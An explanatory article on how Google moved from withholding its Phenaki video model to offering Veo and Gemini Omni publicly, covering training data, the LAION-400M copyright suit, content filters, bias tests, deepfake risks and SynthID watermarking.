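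The package does not include a trained model. The code determines how many layers the network has and how they connect, but the network's abilities depend on its parameters, which start out random. Until someone trains them, any prompt produces noise. The sample code loads a trained compressor from a placeholder address, and its example dataset consists of random numbers labelled "video caption". Users have to supply real videos and computing power themselves.

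Obvious Research, a French laboratory founded by the art

ists' trio Obvious, got further. Its *Phenaki CViViT* offers downloadable weights for the compressor, which the lab trained on WebVid-10M, a public video collection. The lab had to modify lucidrains' code and bring its settings closer to those in the paper. The compressor can only encode and reconstruct existing videos. The lab wrote that it was still working on the second stage, which generates video from text.

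Programmers at LAION, the group behind LAION-400M, also reported results only for the first stage. The part of the network that handled the first frame separately, as in Phenaki, learned very slowly, while the other frames looked much better, so they replaced that part with their own design.

None of the three projects announced a finished text-to-video model. Withholding the weights therefore held back imitators more than withholding the code did, though some may have lost interest as better methods appeared.

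Google does not appear to have released Phenaki later. Villegas and colleagues' demo site has sample videos and a link to the paper, but no model weights and no way to enter a prompt. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents about its models, has no entry for Phenaki.

### From a waitlist to free use

Google instead brought video generation to the public with newer models. In May 2024, 19 months after the Phenaki preprint, it announced Veo and let selected creators try it through a waitlist. Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators* lists Phenaki and Imagen Video among seven earlier projects that Veo builds on, but doesn't specify what Veo took from each.

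Phenaki may have had little technical influence on Veo 3. According to Google's technical report, *Veo*, Veo 3 compresses video before generating it, as Phenaki does, but then removes noise step by step, like Imagen Video, instead of filling in hidden tokens. There is some continuity of staff, since Lanquist (2026) interviewed Mohammad Babaeizadeh, Phenaki's second author, as a member of the team behind Google's newest video models.

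Access widened quickly after the waitlist. Google opened Veo 2 to paying users of its Gemini app in April 2025 and released Veo 3, which adds sound, in May. A year later it introduced Gemini Omni, which creates and edits video from any mix of text, pictures, sound and footage. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reported that subscribers got the first version on the day of the announcement. Google says Omni is replacing Veo in the Gemini app.

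Two updates followed in 2026. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced the first on 27 August. On 5 November, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced the second, which makes 15-second clips and costs 30% less. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that the Gemini app initially limited it to Ultra subscribers, but that anyone could try some of its features free in two other Google products, Flow and Google Vids.

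A single Omni clip is far shorter than Phenaki's two-minute stories, but users can extend it. Google DeepMind advertises that Omni can refer to up to three seconds of video when it makes a new scene. Phenaki could refer to about 0.6 seconds.

### Training data

The Phenaki researchers wanted to understand data better before any release. Google has since described more steps for cleaning its training data, but has said much less about what the data contains.

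Google used its Gemini models to caption the training videos for Veo 2, then removed unsafe captions and personal information, according to its *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025). It also filtered the videos for safety, quality and "compliance", removed near-duplicates, and checked the data for harmful material and for how it represented people. Google described much the same process for Veo 3 and said that removing duplicates makes the model less likely to reproduce particular training examples.

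Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), as first published in May, is briefer. It mentions filtering and removing duplicates, but not personal information. Because the card is so short, the omission does not mean Google dropped that step.

None of these documents names a dataset, gives the amount of data, or reports how much harmful material Google found. The Phenaki paper gives the number of video clips, the proportions of data from each source, and the name of the most troublesome source. Outsiders can therefore assess Phenaki's training data better than that of the models Google sells. Commentators have speculated that Veo was trained on YouTube videos, but Google did not state its sources when it released Veo 3.

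### Ownership and the lawsuit over LAION-400M

Google does not discuss who owns the training material, the concern the Phenaki researchers added in 2023, in its documents on Veo 2, Veo 3 and the first Omni model. The filters for "compliance" may cover copyright, but Google did not define the term.

The question has reached the courts through Imagen, Google's image generator, which was also trained on LAION-400M. Visual artists sued on 26 April 2024, according to *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, published by Saveri Law Firm, which represents them. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2024) summary of the complaint says the artists relied on Google's 2022 statement that Imagen was trained on the collection. The artists said they found their pictures in it by searching for their names on two public websites.

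The artists made two arguments that could also apply to Phenaki. The first is that Google copied their images to train Imagen. The second, according to Saveri Law Firm, is that Imagen's weights transform the artists' work and make the model itself an infringing derivative. If a court accepted the second argument, publishing Phenaki's checkpoints could mean distributing an infringing work, so withholding them was prudent. Withholding them would be no defence against the first argument, because the copying happens during training, whether or not anyone releases the model.

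In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the claims about Imagen, Gemini and four older language products to continue. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee dismisses some infringement claims by visual creators on some models* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims about Veo and several other models with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had failed to connect their works to ten of the models.

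This outcome gives developers a reason to disclose less. The artists could trace their pictures to Imagen because Google had named a dataset that anyone could search. It had named none for Veo, and the claims about Veo failed. The ruling does not prove that legal risk made Google less open about its data, but a lawyer advising the company would have noticed that naming a dataset had helped the artists make their claims.

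The court then had to consider whether thousands of creators could sue together as a class. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reported on a February 2026 hearing about the licences Google holds for content on its platforms. These licences could require the court to examine each creator's position separately. Miller's *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (2026) reported that Google argued it had acquired the books and images legitimately, while the plaintiffs maintained that everyone's case rested on the same systematic copying.

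The case was still active in October 2026. Seven textbook authors had asked to join it and lead a group of their own, but Google and the existing plaintiffs' lead lawyers opposed the request (PayAuthors, *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026).

### Prompt and output filters

Google has made the most visible progress on filtering. For Veo 2, it checked users' requests and the finished videos, and a group outside the development team tested the result. Google reported "low violation rates" in every area of its content policy. It did not publish the rates, the number of test prompts or the highest rate it considered acceptable. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a million requests like those in the test would produce about a thousand forbidden videos.

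For Veo 3, Google tested its filters with prompts designed to elicit violence, hate and sexual content. It also used an automatic classifier that examines the prompt and the video together, because each can be harmless alone but offensive in combination. Google's example was the prompt "image of a pig" paired with a video of a person from a marginalized group. Google concluded that its safeguards "effectively reduced" violations, but again gave no figures.

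Google reports more precisely on quality than on safety. In *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that this cheaper model won 54.6% of comparisons with another version over 1,000 text prompts. On safety, it wrote only that it had seen no regression from Veo 3.1.

Public use exposed gaps in Veo 3's safeguards. In July 2025, the watchdog group Media Matters for America reported that people were posting racist and antisemitic videos made with the model on TikTok. Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica attributed this to vague prompts and to the model's inability to recognize racist tropes, such as monkeys standing in for people. Google's pig example shows that the company had anticipated this kind of insult, but a classifier has less to detect in a video that contains only monkeys than in one that pairs an animal's name with a human face.

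Media Matters' finding shows that harmful videos got through, but not how often. Its report was about hateful videos, not videos of people who had not consented.

Google later settled who decides whether to release a model, which the Phenaki researchers had left open. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the test results before a launch. The role of outside evaluators is less clear. The Veo 2 card lists evaluations by independent experts, but the Veo 3 report mentions four forms of evaluation and describes only three, none of them external.

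Google's view of keeping models private had also changed. Google noted that a model that refused every request would comply with every safety policy but be of no use to anyone. The same objection applies to a model that is never released.

### Bias

The Phenaki researchers had promised to measure bias so that they could reduce it. Google later measured bias in Veo 3. Testers generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, or 2,240 in total, and classified the people shown by perceived skin tone, age and gender.

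Sixteen videos are too few to judge a single profession. If a model showed surgeons as women half the time, a sample of 16 would typically contain six to ten women. The full set is large enough to reveal an overall tendency, and Google found that Veo 3 appeared to favour lighter skin when the prompt did not mention race. Google did not report the size of the effect or any result for age or gender. In smaller tests, it also found that Veo 3 wrongly associated certain words with particular groups.

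The Imagen team had reported in 2022 the same preference for lighter skin. Google released Veo 3 anyway and said it would continue its research. The release did not break the Phenaki researchers' condition, since they never said how much bias was too much. It is harder to reconcile with the Imagen Video team's promise to wait until its concerns, including stereotypes, "are mitigated".

The Veo 2 card and the original Omni Flash card contain no bias results. Google wrote in both cards that it had used varied machine-written captions to help the models represent a wider range of concepts, but it did not show whether this made the videos less stereotyped.

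### Deepfakes, consent and watermarks

Google's own tests support the 2022 worry about fake videos of real people. Google found that Veo 2 could produce deepfakes, though they were worse than those made with dedicated tools. In the Veo 3 report, Google called the deepfakes made from a supplied image "quite good", but they were still worse than those from dedicated tools and harder to control, especially what the person said.

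Google published no experiment to support these judgments. It did not report how many faces it tried or whether viewers mistook the results for real footage. Still, the company had little reason to exaggerate this danger, and its finding confirms that animating a photograph is the ability to worry about.

Omni gives users more control. According to Google DeepMind, a user can supply a video and a picture of a character, and the character will copy the movements and dialogue in the video. This is useful for animation, but without a filter, a user could also supply a photograph of a real person and act out a scene with that person's face.

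Omni also has a consent safeguard. Users can create an avatar that looks and sounds like them, but must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. This presumably makes it difficult to register another person with an old recording. The Next Web's headline said Google was holding back the avatar mode at launch, though the article's summary mentioned only speech editing. Google now advertises avatars.

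The recording protects people only from somebody registering them as an avatar. It does not cover the ordinary photographs that Omni also accepts.

Google is withholding Omni's ability to change what a person says in an existing video, for reasons similar to those of 2022. Google DeepMind wrote that it was restricting this "for now" while working out how to offer it safely. Because the model runs on Google's own servers, the company can switch off one feature and release the rest.

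The main safeguard that the Phenaki researchers did not mention is SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's software can detect. Google began adding it to all Veo videos in its VideoFX tool in May 2024. For Omni, Google DeepMind combines it with C2PA Content Credentials, a standard record attached to a file of how it was made or edited. People can check a video in the Gemini app.

A watermark helps a journalist or a platform find out whether a suspicious video came from Google. It doesn't help viewers who never check, and a missing watermark doesn't prove a video is real, because other companies' models may not add one. A watermark also cannot prevent the harm to someone whose likeness appears in a sexual or humiliating video, which can hurt them even when everyone knows it is fake. Google wrote in the Veo 2 card that SynthID could mitigate deepfakes only "in part".

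### What Google has opened

Google withheld four things in 2022 and now offers the public an equivalent of one of them:

| Withheld in 2022 | Phenaki | Veo and Gemini Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Outsiders have published weights for a compressor only | Google runs the models; users do not receive the weights |
| Code | Outsiders have written free versions | Developers can send requests to the models but do not receive the code behind them |
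| Training data | LAION-400M named; the rest described by size | No datasets named in the documents on Veo 2, Veo 3 and the first Omni model |
| Interactive demo | Prepared samples only | Public apps, some with free access |

Outsiders can now repeat Google's bias test through an app, though Google may change the model before they finish.

Google DeepMind describes its Gemma family of models as open, and it updated several of those models in 2026. Veo and Gemini Omni are not part of that family.
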